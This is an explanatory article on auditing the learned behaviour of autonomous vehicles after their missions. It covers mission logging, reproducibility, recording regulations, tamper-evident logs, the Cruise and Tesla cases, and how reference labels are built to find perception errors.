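# Auditing the learned behaviour of autonomous vehicles after their missions

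## What is audited after a mission, and why a learned system needs it

In a post-mission audit, people review an autonomous vehicle's records after it finishes a task to work out what it did and why. The vehicle may be a robotaxi, a drone, an underwater survey craft or a driverless mining truck. Engineers have long reviewed the logs of machines that went wrong, but much of the software in these vehicles now gets its behaviour from training on data. As a result, its developers often cannot predict what it will do in a particular scene, and can explain it afterwards only with some work.

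A *mission* is one bounded period of autonomous operation with a task, such as a trip, a flight, a survey or a haul. The *mission record* is everything that remains of it: sensor data, the software's internal outputs, the commands to steering and brakes, the software version, messages to and from human operators, and the outcome. How much of this exists depends on logging rules and the manufacturer. A *learned component* is a part of the vehicle's software whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of specified by written rules. A *policy* is the rule, learned or not, that maps a situation to the vehicle's action. A *release* is one fixed version of the software and its network weights, as installed on vehicles.

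### A stop that nobody ordered

When a driverless truck returns from a haul with a stop in its log that nobody ordered, someone has to judge whether the stop was right. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) report that at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs such trucks commercially in Europe, that person has a short ticket describing a visible symptom and a recording that can reach several gigabytes. The time on the ticket may be minutes late, because somebody wrote it in the field after the truck had stopped. The ticket may also include a guess at the cause, which may be wrong.

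Judging whether the truck needed to brake is harder than finding the moment it braked. If the truck had driven into an obstacle, the recording would contain the collision. Because it braked, the recording contains no collision, whether or not there was anything to brake for. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make the general point that a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that braking was necessary. The reviewer has to use data from before the truck braked to reconstruct what would have happened if it had kept going, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

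A reviewer who concludes that the stop was wrong still needs to find the reason, and the obvious one can be false. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, worked with a test car from the robotaxi developer Motional that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator thought the cone was the cause, but when the researchers removed it, the car stopped again. They had fitted the car's learned planner with a layer that passes its decisions through named concepts, and the concept behind the stop was a stopped vehicle ahead, though no such vehicle was there. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the developer's own account, attributes the response to the planner's past training data. The team read the concepts live, with a safety operator on board, and the planner was an early experimental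 version with notable gaps, so this was not a log review of a commercial fleet. But a reviewer of logs can make the same mistake of blaming a visible object when the cause is something the planner learned.

### What each design leaves to read

Which parts of the software a reviewer can inspect depends on how the developer built it. For more than two decades the usual design was a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Sensors collect camera images, distances from radar and lidar (laser ranging), satellite position and acceleration. Localisation places the vehicle on a map. Perception turns the sensor data into objects with a class, a position and a speed, and marks the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into steering,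 throttle and brake commands. Any of these modules may contain trained networks.

Each handover between modules leaves a record that a person can read, so the reviewer of the unexplained stop can trace it backwards. The reviewer first checks whether the planned trajectory ended where the vehicle braked. If it did, the next checks are whether prediction had placed an object across the path, whether that object was in the object list, and whether it is in the camera image. The reviewer should investigate the first handover where the record does not match the scene. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular design.

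In practice, the interfaces between modules are brittle, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with planning, and the planner may work from a delayed or coarse summary that leaves out information it needs. Every module can then pass its own test while the vehicle stops for no reason. Seegers and colleagues note that the effects of timing delays and bad configuration values can also appear far from their source.

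An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that maps sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and acceleration. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network in that version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The simplest end-to-end systems give an auditor very little to read. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites an early one that takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command as input and outputs an action. Between input and output, the auditor has only the network's internal activations, which are large arrays of unlabelled numbers.

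Few current systems are that bare. Guan and colleagues complain that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, since many systems described that way still produce object queries, occupancy maps or other structured outputs internally. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says that the phrase describes a way of training, in which error signals flow back through the whole network, and that a developer can train separate modules that way too. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its own system pass each other both embeddings (vectors of numbers whose meaning training determines) and readable objects, attributes and road elements. An engineer who knows what was in the scene can check the object output separately.

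Waymo has a commercial reason to stress this. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a head start over Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, all of which are building end-to-end systems. Its claim that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar therefore warrants some scepticism. But a competitor's experience supports the narrower claim that these systems are harder to inspect. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that his team used to prefer the modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug".

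A readable output can still mislead, because the planner may not have acted on it. In another of the Motional tests, the car detected a cyclist and stopped. The concept display indicated that the learned planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and follow-up analysis found that a safety backup system had braked the car. An auditor who saw only the object list and the outcome would have found both correct and passed the planner.

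### Why reading the code is not enough

A trained network computes an output *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input from the sensors and *w* is the set of weights, often many millions of numbers. The source code defines *f* by specifying the number of layers and the order in which they multiply and add. Training sets *w* by adjusting the weights until the outputs on a set of examples score well. Two releases with identical code and different weights can therefore drive differently. If a vehicle stops for another vehicle that is not there, an auditor will find no line of code that ordered the stop, and can inspect the weights only as a list of numbers.

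Training also directly constrains the network's output only for the training examples. For every other scene, there is no written specification to check its output against. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider this partly a strength, because networks trained on enough fleet data respond sensibly to construction zones and odd pedestrian behaviour without being programmed to. The phantom stop was also a learned response that nobody programmed.

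An auditor can still learn from the code which data reached the network, how often, and what rules acted on its output. To learn how the network responds to that data, someone has to run it or examine what it did. Past missions provide the largest record of its behaviour under real conditions.

### Faults, errors and learned behaviour

Many failures in a vehicle that relies on neural networks have nothing to do with training. In one incident from Seegers and colleagues' set, a truck came to a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off. It stopped there in some runs and drove onto the edge in others. The software searched for non-drivable terrain only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the planner's data. This is a *programming fault*, because somebody wrote the speed threshold into the software and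 an engineer can find and read it. The repair added hysteresis to the threshold, a margin that keeps the search from switching on or off at every small change of speed.

A *plain perception error* is a wrong reading on one occasion. For example, low sun washes out the camera image for half a second and the detector misses a pedestrian. A missed hazard can look ordinary in a log. In Salako and Muhammad's synthetic example, a vehicle is travelling at 14.5 metres per second with an object 20.9 metres ahead, and the gap is closing at 7.3 metres per second. That leaves just under three seconds before a collision, yet the safety monitor allowed the vehicle's plan. An auditor can tell from such an entry that the software was wrong once, but not whether it will be wrong again.

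An *unwanted learned behaviour* is a regular response acquired through training that the designers did not intend and would reject if they saw it. The stop beside the cone is an example, because it recurred, nobody programmed it, and the researchers worked to remove it. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that a response is regular, which one mission can rarely do. Unwanted learned behaviours are also hard to separate from perception errors. A detector that always misses pedestrians in low sun, because its training data held few such scenes, has an unwanted learned behaviour, even though each miss looks like a one-off error.

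Safety standards make a related distinction. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which the function falls short even though nothing has broken. The phantom stop falls under ISO 21448 because the planner's computation followed its weights exactly.

To reproduce such a response, an auditor needs the weights that produced it. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which the developer selects useful data from the fleet, retrains the model, compresses it and sends it out as an update. Under that scheme the network is frozen between releases, so anyone with the release and the recorded input can run the same computation again. If a system keeps learning while it operates, an auditor can do this only if the system saves its weights as it goes, because the network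 may have changed since the response.

### Who audits, and what they want to know

The developer wants to know what to change in the next release. At Waymo, an AI system called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, and the company uses those events to generate examples of better driving as training data. The operator has to decide sooner whether the vehicle can go back to work, and under what restrictions. On a mine site, an unexplained stop reduces production and weakens the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to run.

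A regulator checks whether there is a defect across a fleet and whether the remedy removed it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked Waymo whether its remedy had worked after a recall over how its vehicles behaved around stopped school buses. It asked because most of the incidents came after the date of the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

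An accident investigator asks how a single event happened and considers everyone and everything that contributed. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a child in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, based its preliminary findings on footage from the vehicle and from a school's surveillance camera. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the findings. The child got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo vehicle, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Much of this account concerns people and cars that the vehicle's software did not control, so an audit of the network alone would leave it out.

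### Before, during and after

Before a mission, developers test a release to decide whether it is fit to deploy. They choose the scenarios, and Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that some possible situations will always go untested. Monitoring during the mission is meant to change what the vehicle does next. For example, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. An audit comes too late to block anything, but the auditor has more time and more powerful computers, can see what happened next, and can compare the event with thousands of other missions.

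The same tool may be used both before and after a software release. Waymo's Critic reviews millions of miles of road driving a week and also evaluates simulated driving. Waymo says that without a good Critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". According to the company's 2025 account, however, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic are all built on one foundation model, so the Critic could inherit a blind spot from that model.

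### The steps in order

The early steps below follow the practice Seegers and colleagues describe for mining trucks, and the last step follows Marko and colleagues' account of repairing vehicles already in service.

1. Secure the mission record and note which release was running.
2. Find the event, from the last moment of normal operation to the first sign of trouble.
3. Put sensor data, internal outputs, commands and operator messages on one timeline.
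4. Settle the reference label, which is the auditor's best account of what was present or what the right output was.
5. Replay or re-simulate the event to estimate what would have happened had the vehicle acted differently.
6. Trace the failure to a component, and keep rival explanations open until the evidence rules them out.
7. If the component is a learned one, find out what in the scene its network responded to.
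8. Search other missions for the same response and estimate how often it occurs.
9. Work out which releases have the problem, correct it, test the correction, and look for the behaviour again in the missions of the next release.

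## What the vehicle records and who can read it

Most of what the sensors picked up is usually gone by the time someone tries to secure a mission record. The developer's engineers decided what the vehicle would keep when they wrote its logging rules, perhaps months before the mission, and an auditor has to work with whatever the vehicle kept under those rules.

### From the sensors to the disk

A recording starts with raw data from sensors that do not all measure at the same instant. In *Fast or Accurate?*, a law article on regulating autonomous vehicles, Cooper and Levy (2022) treat the car as a distributed system, in which separate sensors and computers each have slightly different information about the scene. They use a comparison from computer science, in which several photographers combine their pictures of a sky full of migrating birds. Because the photographers cannot all press the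 shutter at once, a bird may appear twice in the combined picture.

An auditor needs two time stamps for every reading, one for when the sensor took the measurement and one for when the software used it. If a camera's clock runs 100 milliseconds behind the lidar's, readings with the same time stamp will place a car closing at 20 metres per second two metres apart, even though both sensors measured correctly. An auditor who does not know about the offset may blame the perception network for the disagreement. The second time stamp is needed because the planner may have used an object list that was already out of date.

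The vehicle also records intermediate outputs, including the list of detected objects, usually with a confidence score for each, and their predicted paths. The planner may generate many candidate trajectories and drive only one. The rejected candidates are easy to leave out of a log because the vehicle never acted on them, but they can help an auditor locate a fault. If a truck made an emergency stop, for example, the auditor would want to know whether the planner had also generated a plan to slow gently. If it had, something is wrong with how it scores plans; otherwise, the fault is somewhere else.

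The log should also contain the commands to the steering and brakes, along with the component that issued each one. In the Motional test where a backup system braked for a cyclist, a reviewer could have used that field to see that the learned planner had not ordered the stop. A release identifier must cover the network weights and configuration files as well as the code. When remote staff help the vehicle, the log should include the question the vehicle sent, the images on the person's screen, the answer and the delay. Otherwise an auditor may attribute the person's decision to the network.

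### One hour in bytes

A colour camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 30 images a second produces about 187 megabytes a second before compression. Five such cameras produce 933 megabytes a second, and a lidar that returns 1.3 million points a second, at 16 bytes a point, adds 21. This modest set of sensors therefore produces a little under one gigabyte a second. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) gives a similar figure, up to 1 gigabyte a second, for vehicles with redundant cameras and lidar. At that rate, one vehicle produces 3.6 terabytes an hour, and a fleet of 3,000 would produce almost 11,000 terabytes an hour with every vehicle on the road.

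The intermediate outputs are much smaller than the raw data. If perception outputs 200 objects ten times a second and describes each with 50 four-byte numbers, an hour takes up 1.44 gigabytes, about one part in 2,500 of the raw data. A developer can therefore keep the object lists from a whole mission and discard nearly all the images. But the lists contain only what perception detected. If the network missed a pedestrian, an auditor cannot tell that she was there without the image.

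### Ring buffers and triggers

The usual compromise is a *ring buffer*, a fixed block of storage in which new data overwrite the oldest. A buffer with capacity *C* that receives data at rate *r* holds the last *C*/*r* seconds, so a 60 GB buffer receiving 1 GB per second holds the last minute. A *trigger* is a condition, such as a collision or hard braking, that makes the recorder copy the buffer to permanent storage, along with some seconds of later data.

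The choice of triggers largely determines which errors an auditor will see. A phantom stop tends to leave a good trace because the braking sets off the trigger. But if a detector loses a pedestrian for half a second and the vehicle drives past her at full speed as she happens to step back, there is no braking or collision to set off a trigger. A minute later the buffer has overwritten the images, leaving only an object list that omits her. An archive built this way will probably contain many false alarms and few missed detections that led to no braking or collision, which distorts any error rate calculated from it.

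A trigger can also fire at the right moment but save too little data. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Cooper and Levy, the car's sensors gave conflicting information about whether someone was in front of it, and the system failed to resolve the conflict for more than six seconds. A recorder that saved only the five seconds before impact would have missed the start of the failure.

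Engineers can add subtler triggers, such as one that fires when camera and lidar disagree about an object. This would catch some failures that simpler triggers miss, but not cases where both sensors fail together or failures that nobody thought to define.

### Keeping the valuable frames

Yao and Atkins proposed a different rule for what to overwrite. When storage fills up, their Smart Black Box discards the least valuable data, whatever their age. It measures the value of an event by its rarity,

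*v* = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of frames in which that type of event occurs. In their simulated traffic, 92% of frames were normal, which gives each of them about 0.12 bits. A conflict, in which another car cuts in and leaves the recording car far too close behind it, took up 0.15% of frames and gets about 9.4 bits. The recorder rescales these values so that a crash counts as 1, gives some extra value to frames just before and after an event, and compresses low-value images more heavily.

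The test of this recorder used one simulated motorway drive of about three hours and 12 minutes that ended in a crash. The raw images came to roughly 21 gigabytes. With only 500 megabytes of storage, the recorder kept all 541 conflict frames, while an ordinary first-in, first-out recorder using the same compression kept 113. It kept slightly fewer hard-braking frames than the ordinary recorder, 1,599 against 1,719, because it assigned some of the cut-ins a higher value. With 1,500 megabytes, it did better on every type of event.

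This was a good demonstration of the storage idea, but it did not test how reliably a vehicle can detect events. The simulator supplied the exact position and speed of the surrounding cars, and Yao and Atkins assumed that the event detection never erred. On a real road, a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian will also classify the frame as normal. Rarity is also an awkward measure for this kind of audit. An unwanted learned behaviour is by definition regular, and a scheme that values events by rarity would assign it less value the more often it happened.

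The researchers also ran an object detector on the original images and on the compressed ones the recorder had stored, and scored how well the two sets of detections matched, with 1 as perfect agreement. Conflict frames, which the recorder had compressed least, scored 0.80, and normal frames scored 0.47. A person can often still make out everything in a compressed image, but a network that processes it may return different objects from the ones it returned on the road.

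### What an exact re-run needs

An auditor who wants to know why a network gave a certain output would like to run it again and get that output back. A frozen release makes this possible in principle, but the weights and the sensor data are not enough. At each step *t* the software computes something like

(*yₜ*, *sₜ*) = *F*(*xₜ*, *sₜ₋₁*; *w*, *c*, *εₜ*),

where *x* is the sensor input, *y* the output, *s* the memory carried over from earlier steps, *w* the weights, *c* the configuration and *ε* any random numbers.

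To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the software's memory, its random seed and the order in which messages arrived, but a recording may lack any of these. If the recording begins seven seconds before a crash, the software starts the re-run with an empty memory, although on the road it may have been tracking the other car for 20 seconds. Some planners draw candidate trajectories at random, so the auditor needs the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers. The order in which messages arrived determined which lidar sweep the planner used on the road. In a re-run on an office computer, which has more time and less load, the planner may use a more recent sweep.

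Even the arithmetic can differ between runs, because graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel and the order may change. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. The discrepancies inside a network are normally far too small to matter, but one of them can push a detection just over or under its confidence threshold. Cooper and Levy note that computer scientists have methods for re-executing a system from snapshots and logs, but that the non-determinism of autonomous vehicles makes this harder.

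Cooper and Levy's larger concern is who decides what the vehicle logs. Logging uses computing power that the vehicle also needs for driving, so it can't record everything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said in its 2016 policy that vehicles should record at least "all information relevant to the event", which leaves open what is relevant. If no standard defines this in advance, the manufacturer decides, and after a crash it can blame a bug on an unavoidable trade-off between speed and accuracy. Cooper and Levy therefore want specific logging standards before deployment that guarantee enough detail to replay an incident.

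The argument for deciding early what to log rests mostly on general properties of distributed systems, and how much logging would slow a particular vehicle is an open engineering question. But the argument holds even if logging hardly slows the vehicle at all, because no court or regulator can later obtain data that the vehicle never stored.

### What the law required in late 2026

The oldest requirement concerns the event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Yao and Atkins list speed, engine speed, throttle, brake status and acceleration among its contents. The regulation for cars and vans in EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. It also does not require manufacturers to add a sensor just to supply a missing data element.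 An auditor can learn from the recorder that a car braked and how hard, but not what the perception network detected, so the recorder cannot help explain the behaviour of a learned component.

UN Regulation 157 requires more of automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways while the driver may attend to something else. Vehicles with these systems must have a separate data storage system for automated driving. It logs when the lane-keeping system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum-risk manoeuvre (a controlled stop if the driver does not respond), or failed. The entries carry a date and time, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version. An auditor could establish that a vehicle running a particular version began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:03:22, but not what object, real or falsely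 detected, the network was responding to.

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted a broader set of rules, the first global ones for fully automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles will need a storage system that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight. Contracting parties can still block draft Regulation 185 if more than a fifth of them object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Otherwise it will count as adopted, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

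Under the UN expert group's recommendations, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in its *DSSAD guidance document*, the new recorder would log time-stamped events such as activations and fallback responses. It would also store a continuous series of vehicle dynamics and sensor information around triggers such as collisions. A correction to the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. The expert group had already approved definitions for detected objects in February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs notes that the forum amended the recording specifications again in June, so some figures in the final text may differ.

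This would be an advance for auditors, who could compare the image with the list of detected objects and see that the network had missed a pedestrian. However, the rule would only capture misses that ended in a trigger, and the recording would not show why the network missed the pedestrian.

Its reach will also vary by country. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft in January and said the replies would inform the US position, including how it might relate to future domestic action.

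China's mandatory national recording standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026 and covers vehicles that can drive themselves without constant supervision. It requires data on the state of the vehicle and the driving system, the surroundings, and the actions of the people on board. Like the UN draft, it can help an auditor compare what happened outside with what the system reported, but it does not require network activations or rejected plans. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry is also preparing mandatory standards for automated driving that build on the global regulation.

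The main US requirement, NHTSA's 2021 standing general order, requires companies to report crashes but does not require vehicles to carry a recorder. It covers certain crashes that occur while an automated system is driving or shortly after it disengages. Since a 2025 amendment, companies have had five days to report the more serious ones, including any in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian. The report contains the circumstances, the software version and a written narrative. Companies do not have to attach the sensor log or any internal outputs.

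The Santa Monica crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit a child shows how the order works. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency about the crash on the day it happened, 23 January, and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation that same day to find out whether the vehicle had shown enough caution near a school at drop-off time, and how the system is meant to behave in such places. These are questions about a policy, which NHTSA could not answer from a crash form. The report served to start an investigation, through which NHTSA can demand more information from the company.

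### Who can open the record

Investigators need to be able to obtain, decode and trust a vehicle's recordings. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport consultancy TRL, lists what UN regulators have come to expect of stored data: a defined retention period, secure access in a standard format for authorised parties, and protection against tampering. However, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UN expert group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" means.

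In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner or lessee the rights to the data in its event data recorder, and others generally need consent or a court order to read it. A robotaxi company owns its vehicles, so the law gives no such right to a passenger or an injured pedestrian. The company normally keeps the much larger set of sensor and software logs in its own format on its own servers.

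In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status. Investigators could then find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They also thought the public would be unlikely to trust such machines without a recorder, and pointed to aviation, where thorough and independent investigation helped to make people willing to fly.

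The comparison with aircraft recorders is weakest for "internal status". Aircraft engineers know which few hundred quantities to record because they designed the systems that produce them. Nobody designed the individual activations of a trained network, and recording them all would take far more storage than the camera images. For a learned component, it seems better to save what is needed to re-run it exactly and regenerate the activations afterwards. Such a recorder would differ from an aircraft's, and it would work only if investigators also had the weights the vehicle was using.

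Protection against tampering has a fairly standard solution. The recorder computes a short digital fingerprint for each log entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*).

Here *e* is the entry and *H* is a hash function, which practically never gives the same result for two different inputs. If someone alters an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. A company that controls the whole log could still recompute the entire chain, so the recorder should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. The method shows that somebody changed or removed an entry, but it cannot restore the entry. It also does not help with data that the recorder never kept or that a company has but fails to mention. That last problem was central to two cases in the United States.

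#### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. The firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

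Exponent could explain much of the software's behaviour because Cruise had kept detailed data. The vehicle had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs, but never classified or tracked them as a person. An event data recorder would have shown a collision, a stop and a short movement at low speed. Only the camera images together with the detections could show that the software had received information about her and failed to use it.

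The same report describes how Cruise mishandled a good record of the crash. The first video that Cruise received from the car showed the impact but ended before the dragging. A 45-second version that included the dragging arrived early the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials later that day. Cruise's staff meant to rely on the longer video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not bring up the dragging themselves. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

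In a report that Cruise commissioned, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the company had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The crash report it had sent to NHTSA left out the dragging. This omission did not require altering the log, so a chain of fingerprints would still have verified the log as intact.

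#### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the data existed. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver reached for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot requires a supervising driver, so this was not a driverless mission, but the same questions about the record apply.

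Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a data file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file. Years later, a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the file and its upload. Tesla then found the file on its servers. The company said that it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything. Its main defence was that the driver, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, was solely responsible.

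A federal jury in Miami disagreed in August 2025. It put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla has said that it will appeal, so the award is not yet certain. The plaintiffs discovered the file only because they had the physical computer and could pay someone who was able to read it. A fingerprint of the file, lodged with an outside party at the time of the upload, would have shown from the first day that the file existed.

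#### The companies' objections

Manufacturers have two standard reasons for keeping records closed. One is privacy. The vehicle's cameras film people in the street who never agreed to it, and its trip logs show where passengers live and whom they visit. This is a serious objection to publishing the data or keeping them for long, but a weaker reason to refuse access to an investigator who is bound by confidentiality.

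The other is trade secrecy, since a detailed log can expose how a planner scores its options or where a perception system is weak. Under NHTSA's general order, a company may ask the agency to treat the software version and the written narrative of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so. In 2025 it opposed *The Washington Post*'s attempt to obtain such details through the courts, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software performs. Outside researchers could use these details for the same purpose. When the version and narrative are redacted, researchers cannot tell whether a run of similar crashes began with a particular release.

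## Finding errors in the record

Even with a complete log, an auditor has to compare it with another source to find the software's errors. The object list omits whatever the software missed, and a car that was never there gets the same kind of entry as a real one, with a position, a speed and often a high confidence score.

### Building a better account of the scene

Auditors usually compare the detector's output with a reference label, their own best account of the scene. The cheapest way to produce one is to run a larger network over the same recording. This network can take hours and use later frames, whereas the detector on the vehicle has a fraction of a second for each frame and can use only past data. For example, a car 60 metres away may return only a few lidar points, but if the vehicle passes it at close range four seconds later, the network can use the size it measures then to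 label the earlier frame.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo built such a system and describe it in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021). A detector processes five lidar sweeps at a time, and a tracker links its detections of the same object. The system then gathers each object's lidar points from the whole recording. It merges the points from a parked car and fits a single box, but for a moving object it fits a new box in each frame, using the frames before and after it.

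The team scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the reference box was at least 70% of their combined volume. For vehicles, the offline system scored 84.5 and the team's own single-frame detector scored 74.6.

Three experienced labellers also relabelled five of the recordings. They scored 86.5 on average and the system 85.4, but the gap widened to 60.5 against 56.9 when the required overlap rose to 80%. Both were scored against the dataset's published labels, so the scores measure agreement with earlier labelling and not directly with what was on the street. The comparison covered only vehicles. At a busy junction, the system missed people who were sitting down and objects mostly hidden behind others.

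Later systems have improved on this. According to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026), the same sequence of detecting, tracking and refining is now standard. *DetZero* (2023) reports better scores than the average human labeller, but its labels included fewer pedestrians than the human labels did, particularly far away. This is a problem for an audit because if the vehicle and the offline network both miss a distant pedestrian, the two lists match and the auditor sees no error.

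Professional annotators make mistakes too. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) checked labels from leading commercial suppliers and found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Some of the unlabelled vehicles in that dataset were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car. In one 15-second scene from the researchers' own organisation's data, the labellers had missed 24 objects.

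A person or network that works only from the vehicle's recording is limited to the vehicle's viewpoint. If a van hides a child from the roof lidar, it will probably hide her from a camera on the same roof. In *Drones as Annotators*, Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026) avoided this problem by flying a drone 400 feet above an urban junction while a car with lidar drove through it. For an independent check, they drove a second instrumented car through the scene. They took its position from its own lidar and its size from the manufacturer's specifications, so its reference box did not depend on an annotator's judgement.

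Aerial cameras also have blind areas, mostly under treetops and bridges, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). A larger problem is that someone has to put the drone in place beforehand. For an ordinary robotaxi trip, the auditor depends on a nearby camera having recorded the event, such as the school camera that investigators used after the Santa Monica crash.

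Auditors can label stationary objects by comparing records from repeated visits to the same place. If 19 of 20 vehicles detected a stop sign at a corner, the other one probably missed it, unless somebody had removed the sign that day. The right action is harder to label, because it depends on what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently.

### Sonar surveys and the unknown seabed

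Navies reviewed autonomous missions this way before robotaxis carried passengers. When an underwater vehicle returns from surveying an area for mines, analysts go through its sonar images. Traditionally, an expert inspected every sample by eye, as Todd, Rodriguez Pinto and colleagues explain in *Advanced autonomy for UUV based SAS*. Newer software picks out possible objects for the expert to concentrate on.

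It is often impossible to tell from the survey alone whether the software was right. *Automatic target recognition for mine countermeasure missions* explains that sidescan and synthetic aperture sonar cover large areas with less spatial resolution, so the navy sends sensors with finer resolution and a narrower view, such as forward-looking sonar and cameras, to classify and identify the contacts. This second look can show that a contact was a false alarm, such as a rock. But if the software missed a mine, there is no contact and usually no reason for anyone to go back.

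An auditor can estimate the miss rate from exercises in which the organisers laid dummy mines at recorded positions. But those records don't show what else was on the seabed, and dummies on clean sand may be easier to find than old mines covered in growth. A second survey may also be inconclusive. If it shows an object that the first one didn't, the software may have missed the object the first time, sand may have covered it then, or a trawler may have dragged it there since.

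The condition of the seabed can help an auditor judge how far to trust a search that found nothing. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* took sonar images from real exercises off the Belgian coast and divided them between human operators and classification software, using a map of how hard it was to recognise objects on each part of the seabed. An auditor could use a similar map to decide where to look again, since "no contacts" is much stronger evidence over flat sand than over rubble.

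### Outputs that contradict themselves

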